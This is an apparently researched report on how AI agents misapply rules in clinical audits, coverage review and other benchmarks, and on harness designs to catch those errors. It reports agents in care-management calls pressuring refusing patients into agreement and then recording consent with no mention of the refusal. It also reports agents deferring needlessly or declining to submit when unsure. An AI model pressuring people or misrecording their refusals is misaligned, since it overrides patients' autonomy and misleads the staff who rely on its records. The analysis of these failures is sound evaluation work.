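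However, the two rates have different denominators. The published percentages imply that 150 of the 750 cases required deferral and 600 did not. Claude Opus 5 therefore gave unwarranted verdicts in 48 cases and deferred needlessly in 63. For seven of the 16 systems, needless deferrals outnumbered unwarranted verdicts. In a hospital where most records contain enough information to answer the question, staff might notice the needless deferrals more.

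Agents were right only 46% to 67% of the time, depending on the system, when they reported that data were lacking, and 26% to 65% of the time when they called a case medically ambiguous. A bias toward answering would explain why agents commit when they should defer, but not why they also defer when they should answer. They seem to have trouble telling which gaps in a record matter.

The models' stated confidence is a more reliable guide to their errors in some cases than in others. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 4.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 26.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to high changed accuracy by only 0.7 points, so too little reasoning is probably not the main cause of the errors.

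### Ending the search too soon

An agent that finds one plausible trigger may stop looking for others. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, studied this problem using blood cancer cases. They gave 32 models 20 difficult cases, each in three rounds that ran from the first clinic visit to long-term treatment planning. In each round, a model could request information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis, the alternatives it had considered, and a treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%.

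The models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when molecular and genetic results that affect the choice of treatment became available. Models that obtained more information also scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). But a stronger model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better, so the correlation does not prove that asking for more would have helped. Giving the models the results they failed to request could show whether it would.

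A result that the agent never requested is strictly missed evidence rather than a misapplication, but deciding to stop looking for evidence is a judgment that an early diagnosis may influence. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the last round. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early errors and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

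Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, or holding on to a first impression. They report that wrong diagnoses persisted at a rate of 65.6% and correct ones at 49.2%, a ratio of about 1.3, though they describe it as nearly twice the rate. Some of the apparent anchoring arises because the last round required a more exact answer. In one case, models correctly updated their diagnosis to acute myeloid leukemia but lost credit for leaving out part of its formal classification.

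The models' written reasoning scored well, averaging 8.2 on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning across 17 models. Braitsch and colleagues found reasoning errors in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations, although fewer than half of all diagnoses in the study's last round were fully correct. Many wrong answers must therefore have come with reasoning in which they found no error. Anyone who tries to explain an agent's failures by reading its reasoning will miss these cases.

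Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a study by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in which 21 models received 29 cases in stages. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the alternatives. The cases differed from those in the blood-cancer study, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. Still, a model that receives all the facts may reach the right diagnosis without weighing the alternatives, while one that has to decide what to look for next needs to weigh them.

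### A cough that began before the drug

A familiar pattern can also override facts the agent already has. Peter Farag, an internal medicine physician, tested this with a single prompt in September 2025 and posted about it on LinkedIn. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes that test and a rerun in March 2026.

In the prompt, a woman with asthma and recent weight gain starts coughing. She then sees her doctor for a routine checkup, forgets to mention the cough, and leaves with a prescription for enalapril, a blood-pressure drug. The model has to ask questions until it can confidently identify what triggered the cough. A dry cough is a well-known side effect of enalapril, but this patient was coughing before she took it.

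In the first test, all eight models' answers named enalapril as the cause, and none included a question. Some recommended stopping the drug, which could leave the patient's high blood pressure untreated. In the rerun, Farag tested 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, Grok 4.20 was right some of the time, and the other 11 always failed.

At one point in the first test, Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that the cough had begun before the first dose but still attributed it to the drug. This makes it unlikely that the model had simply missed the order of events. Farag suggests that medical text so often links dry coughs to drugs like enalapril that the association overrides the dates.

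This is plausible, but a single prompt cannot establish it. Farag could test this by replacing enalapril with a drug that does not cause coughs. If the models then got the order of events right, their association of enalapril with coughs would be the likely cause of the error, but if they blamed the new drug too, the problem would be how they handle dates. The prompt is also more useful for identifying a wrong answer than for confirming a right one. Farag's intended answer is silent reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn, but the description alone cannot rule out the patient's asthma as the cause of the cough.

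### Rules about the right subject that do not apply

A rule can mention exactly what the record contains and still not cover the case. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice this in content moderation. A model reads a policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then lists every rule the chatbot broke.

Some of the rules are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but do not apply to what happened. In one example, the conversation mentions location data, and a rule restricts advice to publish someone's exact whereabouts. The chatbot gave no such advice, so it did not break the rule. A model that matched the rule to the conversation by keywords would report a violation. The equivalent error in the kidney audit is to apply the thresholds to a high creatinine value without checking whether the patient is on dialysis.

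Zhang and colleagues used the same 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, each rule stands alone. The middle level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make one stricter. The hardest level also rewrites the policy in terms of invented concepts, so models cannot rely on what they already know. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest.

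These scores are low partly because small errors add up. The policies contain about 20 rules on average. A model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right in 54% of cases. It would get every criterion right 76% of the time on a coverage policy with nine criteria, the average in χ-Bench, and 22% of the time on one with 50. A misjudged criterion does not always change the decision, for example when the patient clearly fails another required criterion.

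The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is better evidence about causes than either score alone, because the conversations stayed the same while the rules became interdependent. Longer policies may explain part of that drop. The further drop to 12.9% could reflect misreading as much as misapplication, since the models had to learn new concepts before they could apply them.

### Chains left unfinished

When rules depend on each other, an agent can apply each one correctly but stop too early. For example, a patient has no creatinine reading from before the scan, but the record documents chronic kidney disease, so the rule allows an estimated baseline. The agent calculates the estimate, compares it with two later readings, finds no significant rise and answers No.

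But the audit allows a No only if the patient's chronic kidney disease has not reached stage 4. The agent used that diagnosis to estimate the baseline and should also have checked the stage, even though the arithmetic did not require it.

In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built RuleWorld, a benchmark of rule chains in which the conclusion of one rule determines which rule comes next, for up to four steps. The rules are deliberately strange (entering a forest sets a person on fire, for example), so models cannot guess the answers from general knowledge. Models have to find each rule in a large collection, and the researchers argue that this becomes unreliable because the relevant rule keeps changing.

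They then trained a model to search the rules again at each step and replace those it no longer needed. Its average accuracy was up to 19 percentage points higher than with other methods. This gain supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training also changed how the model found rules initially. It also suggests that an agent following a long protocol should go back to the text after each intermediate result.

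### When the decision does not follow from the reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol's answer of "No" may or may not have contradicted its reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) studied such contradictions in poker, where software can calculate a reference action for every decision.

The rule compares the player's chance of winning with the pot odds, the chance of winning at which paying to stay in the hand would break even. The player should fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). Wang had each agent write down both estimates, the rule and its decision before acting.

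In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. It correctly restated the rule, which was to raise if its chance of winning was above 21.7%, but then decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength". It replaced the rule with its own impression of the hand. The kidney-audit agent that dismissed a rise of 0.35 as trivial made the same kind of error.

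Of the 653 wrong decisions by Haiku that Wang could analyze, 33.4% were misapplications of a correctly stated rule, 37.8% were due to poor estimates and 28.8% were borderline cases. On the same task, misapplication accounted for only about 8% of errors by DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length.

The agents almost always carried out the decision they had stated. Haiku's action contradicted its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek's 1.4%. But when a program inferred Haiku's decision from its free-text reasoning, the apparent rate of contradiction rose to 26.4%. The program often picked up an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected. The same mistake could also inflate other counts of mismatches between an agent's account and its actions, such as those in χ-Bench's error labels. These counts are much more reliable when the agent states its decision on an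 explicit line.

Wang also tested what causes misapplications by telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without qualitative caveats. This cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so an inability to compare two numbers cannot explain all of them. Wang attributes the errors partly to hedging. In 99.5% of its misapplications, Haiku acted more cautiously than the rule required.

The evidence for hedging is weaker than that figure suggests. When the rule requires a raise, an agent can only err toward caution, so the percentage depends on how often the rule required one. The new instruction also told agents they must raise whenever the rule required it, even with a weak-looking hand, so it may have made them bolder as well as more likely to follow the rule.

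### Guidelines that do not suit the patient

Applying a medical rule mechanically can be a mistake. A guideline may recommend a drug that prevents heart attacks over the next ten years, but the drug is of little use to someone in the last weeks of life. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of this kind in a test on records from Britain's National Health Service.

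The study sampled 300 adults from the records of Cheshire and Merseyside, a region in northwest England, and kept 277 after removing cases with poor data. The sample deliberately included many patients with complex conditions or risky prescriptions. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed each record for medication problems and proposed what to do about them. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then judged its findings.

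The model flagged every patient in whom the clinician found a problem, and correctly cleared 83.1% of those without one. But it both identified all the problems and proposed the right response for only 46.9% of patients. Measuring only whether it flagged the right patients would have made it look far better.

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures by the model in 148 patients and sorted them into five patterns: overconfidence when the record was uncertain, applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, misunderstanding how care works in practice, factual errors, and what they call "process blindness". Failures to account for context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one, which implies about 25 factual errors. The patterns also appeared in other models.

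These judgments describe what went wrong but do not explain why. One clinician made them after seeing the model's answers, and both the clinician and the model worked from coded records without doctors' notes. The model also had no guideline text, so when it followed a guideline too rigidly, it was working from memory. The researchers did not test whether providing the guideline, with its exceptions, would have corrected the advice.

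Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, show why such a test matters. They scored 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities and attributed 35% to 48% of the failures to an inability to tailor medical knowledge to the patient. Yet supplying retrieved medical knowledge recovered much of the lost performance, so they concluded that the failures stem from gaps in knowledge, not weak reasoning. Retrieval may have fixed different failures from the ones they attributed to tailoring. But where it fixed the same ones, the original label was wrong or incomplete, because the model needed more knowledge and was not simply misapplying what it had.

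Whether rigidity counts as an error also depends on the agent's job. An agent advising a doctor should notice when a recommendation does not suit the patient, but an agent auditing a record against fixed criteria usually has no authority to make its own exceptions. The instruction that helped Haiku play poker would probably also help the agent that dismissed the rise of 0.35, but it could make a medication reviewer worse.

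### Refusals turned into consent

Sometimes a rule requires the agent to stop when the task seems to require it to continue. In χ-Bench's care-management tasks, the agent phones patients about joining a care program, and in 15 of the 25 tasks the patient first refuses. The protocol treats a clear refusal as final. Chen and colleagues classed 337 of the 1,350 runs with refusing patients, or one in four, as improper consent. In those runs, the agent kept reframing the offer until the patient said yes.

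The call to the patient with kidney failure and diabetes was one of them. The agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, asked whether he would like to decline, then offered him a customized version of the program. Once he gave in, it recorded him as engaged, with consent obtained. A nurse reading that entry later would see no sign that he had first refused.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with a call to a woman with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and kidney disease. She also refused at first, citing her autonomy and too many calls. Claude Opus 4.6 told her what the program could and could not do, promised no benefits and assured her it would not involve her daughter. She agreed to enroll, then disclosed that she was taking her blood thinner only every other day because of its cost. Chen and colleagues count this run as a success because the agent was open about the program's limits and did not pressure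 her. Still, both calls went from refusal to agreement, and an agent that read the protocol strictly might have ended both much sooner.

Pressure to complete the task could explain the improper consents. The agents' instructions call for a finished assessment and care plan, and a patient who stays out of the program cannot have these. But an agent might also mistake a refusal for hesitation, and the transcripts are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Chen and colleagues could rerun the calls with an instruction that recording a refusal also completes the task. If improper consents became much rarer, pressure to complete the task would be the likely cause.

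Agents also sometimes stop before finishing a task. Grok 4.3, running in a harness called Hermes, had all the information it needed to submit the request for repair of a torn shoulder tendon, but it left the form blank and recommended next steps instead.

χ-Bench's scoring, which gives no credit for accepting a refusal, adds to the problem. Chen and colleagues even have a failure label for agents that treat the patient properly but do not win agreement. A developer who trained an agent on this score would reward it for overcoming refusals that the protocol tells it to accept.

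## Giving agents long reference documents: what it fixes and what it leaves

Giving an agent the documents that contain the rules should help if it never saw the relevant rule, but not if it had the rule and misjudged the patient. Three research groups have tested this by changing what agents could read while keeping the cases the same. In effect, they ran the substitution test on many cases at once, although two of the groups removed whole collections of documents instead of supplying single rules.

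### RuleTrek: finding the rules and applying them

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 240 problems, each with a set of rule documents and a set of case files. None of the problems is medical. The rules come from tax calculation, cybersecurity standards, software policies, public procurement, games, and PostgreSQL, a database program. But the work resembles clinical review because the facts are scattered across spreadsheets, logs and messages, and an average problem involves nine rules, some of which depend on others.

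For each problem, a language model mapped the rules that decide the answer and the links between them, such as which rules are exceptions to others. Human experts corrected the map against the original documents. The model then wrote a small scenario for each rule and merged the scenarios into one case, which the experts checked and solved.

The agents faced the same problems under three conditions. In rule identification, they were given the documents and the case files and had to list the relevant rules and their links, without solving the problem. In rule deduction, they were given the experts' map instead of the documents and had to solve the problem. In the end-to-end condition, they had to find the rules in the documents and solve the problem. The best of 11 models, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 62.47%, 60.43% and 55.29%, respectively.

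The 62.47% for rule identification is scored differently from the other two figures. A judge model grades the accuracy of the list and its links, whereas in the other conditions a wrong answer scores zero and a right one is graded on the quality of its reasoning. The scores therefore do not show that agents find rules slightly better than they apply them. The 60.43% and the 55.29% can be compared because their conditions use the same scoring and differ only in access to the rules.

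Even when given the correct rules, GPT-6.1 Sol fell almost 40 points short of a perfect score, and no improvement in finding rules could recover those points. Having the rules raised its score by 5.1 points, about a ninth of the 44.7 points it had lost in the end-to-end condition. The other ten models gained between 2.7 and 10.1 points.

Misapplied rules do not account for all of those 40 points. The agent still had to find the facts in the case files, and it could misread the map or run out of time. Even a correct answer can lose a few points for its reasoning. The figure is best read as a limit on what better rule retrieval could achieve on these problems.

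The average also hides large differences between subjects. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores:

| Subject | With the experts' map | Finding the rules itself | Gain from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 86.4% | 85.9% | 0.5 |
| Games | 69.2% | 72.0% | −2.8 |
| Software policy | 68.0% | 59.3% | 8.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 56.8% | 47.8% | 9.0 |
| Procurement | 43.1% | 26.9% | 16.2 |
| PostgreSQL | 25.2% | 25.5% | −0.3 |

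Each row covers only 30 to 48 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. But procurement and PostgreSQL clearly need different remedies. Better retrieval could help a good deal with procurement, whereas on PostgreSQL the agent did just as badly with the right rules as without them.

Yuan and colleagues also sorted GPT-6.1 Sol's end-to-end failures by the earliest decisive error. In 54.9% of them, the agent had the relevant material but chose the wrong set of rules. Many of these runs would probably have failed later anyway, since the map produced only a small gain. If choosing the wrong rules had been their only problem, supplying the right ones should have raised the score well above 70%. Sorting failures by the earliest error leaves out any later ones.

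Some failures did result from one missing rule. In a tax problem, a taxpayer had a short-term loss of $5,000 and a long-term gain of $35,000. The rules require combining these into a net gain of $30,000 before applying any tax rate. Qwen3.8 Flash found the later steps of the calculation but not the rule about combining, so it treated the loss as the whole result and calculated a tax of $16,564. With the map, it combined the amounts and got the correct tax of $15,644, in six steps instead of 15.

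The average end-to-end score across the 11 models fell from 76.5% on problems with at most three rules to 23.6% on those with 14 or more. Medicare's lung-screening policy is near the easy end of that range, and a surgical policy with dozens of criteria is beyond the hard end.

### Removing parts of χ-Bench's handbook

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the handbook and reran χ-Bench with GPT-5.5 in Codex. One part, the domain handbook, covers procedure, such as how a nurse should conduct a review and what a letter to the patient must contain. Another, the medical library, holds the coverage policies, drug criteria and clinical guidelines.

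The agent's success rate on utilization review fell from 32.0% to 17.3% without the domain handbook but barely changed without the medical library. This is surprising because the medical library contains the criteria for approving or denying a service.

The fall was 11 fewer successes in 75 runs, on only 25 tasks, so chance could explain some of it. The success rate also fell, to 25.3%, when Chen and colleagues changed only the format of the tools, from structured calls to typed commands.

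It is also unclear how the agent managed without the medical library, since the judge requires the agent to name the policy section behind its reasoning. The case files may have supplied that information. Four of the 25 tasks begin at the peer-to-peer call, after a nurse and a physician have recorded their reviews. In the main experiment, those four tasks produced about 198 of the 419 successful utilization-review runs. In one of these tasks, a request for a CT scan of the digestive tract, the agent read the earlier reviews and identified the policy before the call.

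The pass rate also had little room to fall on the tasks that depend most on the criteria, since agents in the main experiment passed only 5.9% of runs on tasks with ten or more criteria. They opened few of the required policies even when they had the library, so removing it may have changed little about how they worked.

In prior authorization, the agent did modestly better with neither part of the handbook than with just one. According to Chen and colleagues, this is because an agent with one part kept checking and refused to submit when it was unsure, while an agent with neither went ahead and submitted. With the full handbook, the agent completed 29.3% of tasks.

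In eight of the 25 prior-authorization tasks, the clinic should submit the request, and in the other 17 the agent should first obtain something that is missing. The eight account for about 270 of the 298 successful prior-authorization runs in the main experiment, because agents almost never completed the other 17. An agent that always submitted would therefore lose very little on this score, but a real clinic would see many of its requests returned. The result is weak evidence that handbooks make agents worse at judging cases.

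Care management shows nothing either way, since GPT-5.5 completed only 1.3% of those tasks even with the full handbook.

### Withholding the policy documents in CliniCARE-Bench

Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems on 148 audit cases with and without the policy documents, and with web search turned off throughout:

| Model | With documents | Without documents | Change in correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|
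| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 70.9% | +1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 70.9% | −3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0% | 72.3% | −7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.5% | 62.2% | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0 |

Chance could explain each of these changes. Together, the five systems got 518 of 740 verdicts right with the documents and 513 without them. Chatrath and colleagues had expected agents without the documents to miss more of the medically ambiguous cases, but the set contains only 14 of those. Without the documents, two systems recognized three fewer, two recognized one more, and one did not change.

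A test of this size could easily have missed a benefit of two or three percentage points. The test also measured only the verdicts. Without the documents, an agent cannot cite the rule it used, so a reviewer cannot check whether it used the right one.

### Why removing documents hurt in one benchmark and not the other

One likely explanation is that the models already knew CliniCARE-Bench's rules. Its documents include KDIGO's kidney criteria, Medicare's sepsis measure and other published guidance, all of which probably appeared in the models' training data. The procedures in χ-Bench's handbook were new to the models because Chen and colleagues developed the handbook for the benchmark. Bergamaschi and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since web search helped their models mainly with international or newly updated guidance.

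The CliniCARE-Bench questions already contain much of what an agent needs, including all four that Chatrath and colleagues published in full. The kidney question includes instructions for choosing the baseline. A question on whether a patient had a CT or MRI scan includes a warning that an order alone is not enough to decide when a radiology report is available. The medication question specifies which lists to compare and requires the agent to escalate any difference whose intent is unclear. A question on long-term kidney function gives the measure to use and suitable equations for calculating it.

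The clinicians marked each decision rule as coming from a named guideline, from general clinical knowledge or from a choice made for the benchmark. Some of the audit rules may therefore not be in the documents, and withholding the documents would not deprive an agent of those rules.

The wording of a question can change what agents do. When Chatrath and colleagues revised the questions' guidance on ambiguity, agents recognized roughly three times as many of the ambiguous cases, but overall accuracy stayed flat. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the measurement comes from an earlier version of the benchmark.

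The two explanations lead to different advice. If the models know the rules from training, the documents matter most for local or recently changed rules. If the questions supply the rules, a builder could get the same benefit by writing the key criteria into the agent's instructions. Chatrath and colleagues could distinguish between the explanations by withholding the documents on all 750 cases. They could then compare results for rules that come from published guidelines with results for rules that do not, and results for questions that state their criteria with results for questions that leave them out.

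Under either explanation, an agent can know the rule and still get the case wrong. The hardest of the 25 audits involves CURB-65, a widely published five-item score for the severity of pneumonia. With the documents available, the 16 systems averaged only 37.1% on this audit. Facts missing from the records or mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the low average, but unfamiliarity with CURB-65 probably does not.

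### Whole documents, selected passages or a navigable handbook

The simplest way to give an agent a governing document is to put the whole document in the model's context. This avoids the risk that a search will return a rule without its exceptions, but the model can still overlook an exception.

When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed requirement per run in their office tasks, the best agents' success rates roughly doubled. Agents with the whole handbook available often did nearly everything right but still broke one rule, which can be enough to reverse a coverage decision.

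The main drawback is the volume of text. A model receives its context again at every step, so a 15,000-token handbook adds about 255,000 tokens of input over a 17-step task. The longest handbook in those office tasks, at about 79,000 tokens, would add 1.3 million. Caching makes repeated text cheaper, but it doesn't make the relevant rule easier to notice. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, models followed guidance better with a condensed extract than with the full article.

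Passage retrieval keeps the context short by giving the model only the parts of a document that match a search. It suits a large library in which most of the text is irrelevant to any one case. The search may, however, return a rule without its definition or exception, much as Qwen3.8 Flash found the later tax rules but not the one that came before them.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of software that checks contracts against an organization's policies, compared two approaches on five nondisclosure agreements, giving the model the full contract and retrieving only selected passages. On F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed violations, models given the full contract scored between 42.2 and 42.9, and the best version of passage retrieval scored 42.5. A language model usually chose better passages than a search for similar wording did, but retrieving more than three passages added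 little.

These passages came from the contract under review, which corresponds to the patient's record, not from the policy. The comparison is therefore more informative about retrieving evidence than about retrieving rules. Still, it suggests that choosing better passages will not help much if the model struggles to judge them. The models reported far too many violations in both conditions. The study's own method, which turns policies into formal checks, scored 73.7.

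A navigable handbook lets the agent look up what it needs in a large library. χ-Bench's handbook is organized like a manual for a new employee. The agent uses a contents page to find the section for its role, which opens with a chapter on the workflow. It can reach the medical library and the software tutorials from any section. Because the agent can open whole documents, it can see exceptions that passage retrieval might leave out. But this only helps if the agent opens the documents, which agents in χ-Bench often failed to do.

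Adding worked examples to the handbook does not seem to help. Chen and colleagues gave three combinations of harness and model either one or three successful cases from each domain to read, then tested them on the remaining tasks. Success rates fell in four of the six comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose by one point in the other. Reading a few examples beforehand did not noticeably improve the agents' judgment, although Kant thought that practice with examples improves a person's judgment.

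None of these studies compares the three arrangements on the same clinical cases. Until one does, a sensible compromise is to use search or a contents page to find the governing document, then have the agent read that document in full. Most coverage policies are short enough for this. For a protocol of hundreds of pages, how the builder divides the text matters more.

### Keeping exceptions with their rules

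A search tool normally works on pieces of a document. If the builder cuts the text every few thousand characters, a cut can fall between "these thresholds apply" and "unless the patient is on dialysis".

*Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) instead describes a way to split policy documents where the subject changes. A language model reads the text in 6,000-character windows, each overlapping the previous one by 400 characters, and marks the logical boundaries. After the last window, the software checks the length of each piece, and the model proposes further cuts for any piece longer than 4,000 characters. The paper cites earlier work in which splitting text at logical boundaries improved retrieval and the answers that depended on it.

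This keeps a rule and its exception together if they appear in the same short section. A rule with a long list of exceptions could exceed 4,000 characters, and the extra cut might then separate them. It also doesn't help when the exception is on another page, so the builder has to attach the exception to the rule, either by copying it into the same piece or by adding a link that the search tool always follows. RuleTrek's maps contain such links for exceptions, definitions, deadlines and rules that override others.

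Dividing the text takes fairly little work. A 15,000-token handbook would need roughly a dozen windows, and the division has to be redone only when the document changes. Linking the rules takes more work because someone has to check the links. Yuan and colleagues had experts verify every map. A hospital that skipped this step could attach an exception to the wrong rule and repeat the error in every case.

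A builder can test the result before any agent uses it. Someone who knows the protocol lists its exceptions, then runs the searches an agent would be likely to make for the main rules. If a search for "creatinine" returns the thresholds without the dialysis exclusion, the text needs to be divided or linked differently.

### Labels for version and scope

Before the agent starts searching, the harness can use labels to remove documents that are out of date or meant for somewhere else. A useful label records when a rule takes effect, when it ends, which plan or hospital it covers, and which document replaced it.

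The harness should select the version in effect on the date of service, not the newest one. An insurer reviewing a lung scan from January 2022 needs Medicare's earlier criteria, because the current ones took effect that February. An agent left to choose might well pick the newer document.

Evidence that labels help is still limited. Agents in *Context2Agent Bench* handled draft pages with visible dates well, but the study did not test them on the same pages without dates.

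Labels also fail when people change the rules somewhere else. In one of Panavas and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to schedule exit interviews at a fictional university. The procedure is in a 41-page manual, but its author has amended it by email, and the instructions make the amendments binding. A label would correctly show the manual as current, but an agent that relied on the manual alone would still schedule the interviews wrongly. An insurer that announces a temporary change by email needs to add it to the policy, or at least to the label.

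The main drawback is upkeep, and a wrong label can do more damage than no label. An agent has some chance of opening the right document if it is unlabeled, but if someone enters the wrong end date, the harness hides that document from every case. The harness should therefore keep a list of the documents it removed, and should defer the case when no remaining document covers the date of service.

### Requiring the agent to open and quote the rule

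An agent that has the right document may still answer from memory. To prevent this, the harness can reject any judgment on a criterion until the log records that the agent opened the relevant passage. It can also require the agent to quote the text it relied on and then restate the rule in its own words.

The restatement makes misreadings easier to see. An agent could quote the kidney criteria correctly, including the "or", and then write that the patient must meet both thresholds. A reviewer who saw only the quotation would miss the mistake.

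χ-Bench and CliniCARE-Bench already require agents to cite the policy behind their reasoning, but this has not been enough to prevent errors. In CliniCARE-Bench's withholding experiment, agents that had the documents to cite were no more reliably accurate than agents that had none.

Requiring an agent to quote the rule may therefore do more to expose errors than to prevent them, at least where the model already knows the rule. It should prevent more errors with local rules, which the model is likely to misremember or not know. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of requiring a quotation. A simple test would be to give agents policies with altered thresholds, run the same cases with and without the requirement, and count how often the agents use the standard threshold instead.

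Requiring an agent to find, quote and restate a passage for each criterion adds steps. A case with nine criteria could need this done nine times, and one with 50 would need far more. Nearly half of the χ-Bench runs that stalled or gave up had reached the 30-minute limit, so a builder who adds this requirement may also need to allow more time.

The harness seems to strongly affect how well agents support their statements. In CliniCARE-Bench, the cited evidence supported about 96% of clinical claims in Codex and 88% in Claude Code, with small differences between models in the same harness. But Codex ran only OpenAI's models and Claude Code only Anthropic's, so the gap could also come from how each developer trains its models. A builder could test this by running one model in several harnesses and comparing its citations.

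### Checking the quotation

A program can check that a quotation exists by searching for its words in the document. It needs to ignore line breaks and other formatting differences, especially when the policy was converted from a PDF. The check takes almost no computation and gives the same answer every time. CliniCARE-Bench uses a looser version, which confirms that the cited document and line numbers exist but does not compare the wording.

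This catches invented rules, but agents more often cite a real passage that does not support their claim. To detect that, a person or another model has to compare the passage with the agent's statement of the rule.

Models are fairly consistent when judging whether a passage supports a claim. In CliniCARE-Bench, agreement among several models on this task was about 0.86 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether an agent had investigated properly was lower, at about 0.65.

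Even a consistent second reader will sometimes reject a sound citation, and these false alarms add up when a case has many criteria. If it wrongly rejected 5% of sound citations, and its mistakes were independent, 37% of cases with nine criteria would have at least one false alarm. The harness should send a rejected citation back to the agent for another attempt before involving a person. Correct rejections would add work too, because unsupported citations are common.

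The second reader also needs more than the quotation. In CliniCARE-Bench, the judge receives only the cited passage, so it cannot detect an exception on another page. Chatrath and colleagues partly fill this gap by having experts list the governing documents for each audit and comparing that list with the documents the agent cited. The comparison needs no model, but experts have to write a list for every type of question.

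The kidney audit shows which errors these checks would catch:

| What the agent did | Do the quoted words exist? | Does the passage support the restated rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a threshold and a quotation for it | No | – | Caught by the program |
| Quoted "or" but restated it as "and" | Yes | No | Caught by the second reader |
| Quoted the thresholds but never opened the page on dialysis | Yes | Yes | Missed, unless something checks for omissions |
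| Quoted a superseded version | Yes | Yes | Missed, unless something checks the date |
| Quoted and restated the rule correctly, then subtracted from the wrong baseline | Yes | Yes | Missed |

The agent in the last row opened the right document, copied the right words and understood them, but then chose the wrong number from the patient's record. A more careful check of the quotation would not catch this error, because the quotation is correct.

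Chatrath and colleagues leave application out of their citation scores for this reason and measure it through the verdict and the investigation. Across their 16 systems, the share of policy citations with real support is almost uncorrelated with accuracy (a correlation of 0.06). An insurer that chose an agent for its citation quality would get decisions that are easier to review but not necessarily more correct.

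## Making the application step checkable

To catch an agent that quotes the rule correctly but takes the wrong number from the chart, a reviewer needs to see which fact the agent compared with which criterion, and what it concluded. Most reports spread this over several paragraphs. If the agent instead fills in a table with one row per criterion, a reviewer can check each judgment separately, and software can make some of the judgments.

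### A sleep study, row by row

One utilization-review case in χ-Bench concerns a 52-year-old man with 18 months of daytime sleepiness and snoring, whose breathing sometimes stops while he sleeps. His doctor suspects obstructive sleep apnea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep, and asks the insurer to pay for an overnight study in a sleep laboratory. The insurer's policy has nine criteria, and the correct decision is approval. The first two rows below follow Chen and colleagues. The section numbers, the dates and the third row are fictional.

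| Criterion | Citation | Evidence | Date and source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented symptoms for at least 30 days | Section 2.1 | 18-month history | Primary-care note, March 3, 2026 | Met |
| Epworth Sleepiness Scale of at least 10 | Section 2.2 | Score of 14 out of 24 | Chart, March 3, 2026 | Met |
| Airway examination in the past 6 months | Section 2.3 | None found | Searched clinic notes and referral letter, September 2025 to March 2026 | Cannot tell |

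A reviewer can catch a misreading by comparing the criterion in the first column with the policy, and a misapplication by checking whether the entries in each row agree. If the agent had written "14" and then "not met", they could see the mistake without opening the chart. Missed evidence is harder to spot, so the third row lists where the agent looked. A reviewer who knows that this clinic files airway examinations under "procedures" can see that the agent never searched there.

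When a criterion involves choosing between values, the row needs to include all of them. If the row listed only 1.1 and 1.25, the agent that measured the kidney patient's rise from 1.1 would look correct. Including the earlier 0.9 and its date makes the mistake obvious.

A missing row is harder to notice than a wrong one, so it is safer for a person to list the criteria once for each policy and have the agent fill in the rows.

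### How the roll-up rule treats a gap

The missing airway examination may or may not matter, depending on the roll-up rule. Here are three versions of the patient, with the result under each rule:

| Symptoms | Sleepiness score | Airway examination | "All of these" | "Any of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Cannot tell | Defer | Met |
| Met | Not met | Cannot tell | Not met | Met |
| Not met | Not met | Cannot tell | Not met | Defer |

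In the first version, the insurer should request the examination under an "all" rule but has no reason to request it under an "any" rule. In the second, requesting it under an "all" rule would only delay a denial.

Real policies often put one group of criteria inside another. Suppose this one required the symptoms, the score, and either an airway examination or a body mass index of at least 30. The man's index is 31.2, so he meets the inner group and the missing examination doesn't matter. A reviewer who stopped at the first "cannot tell" would hold up a request that the policy allows.

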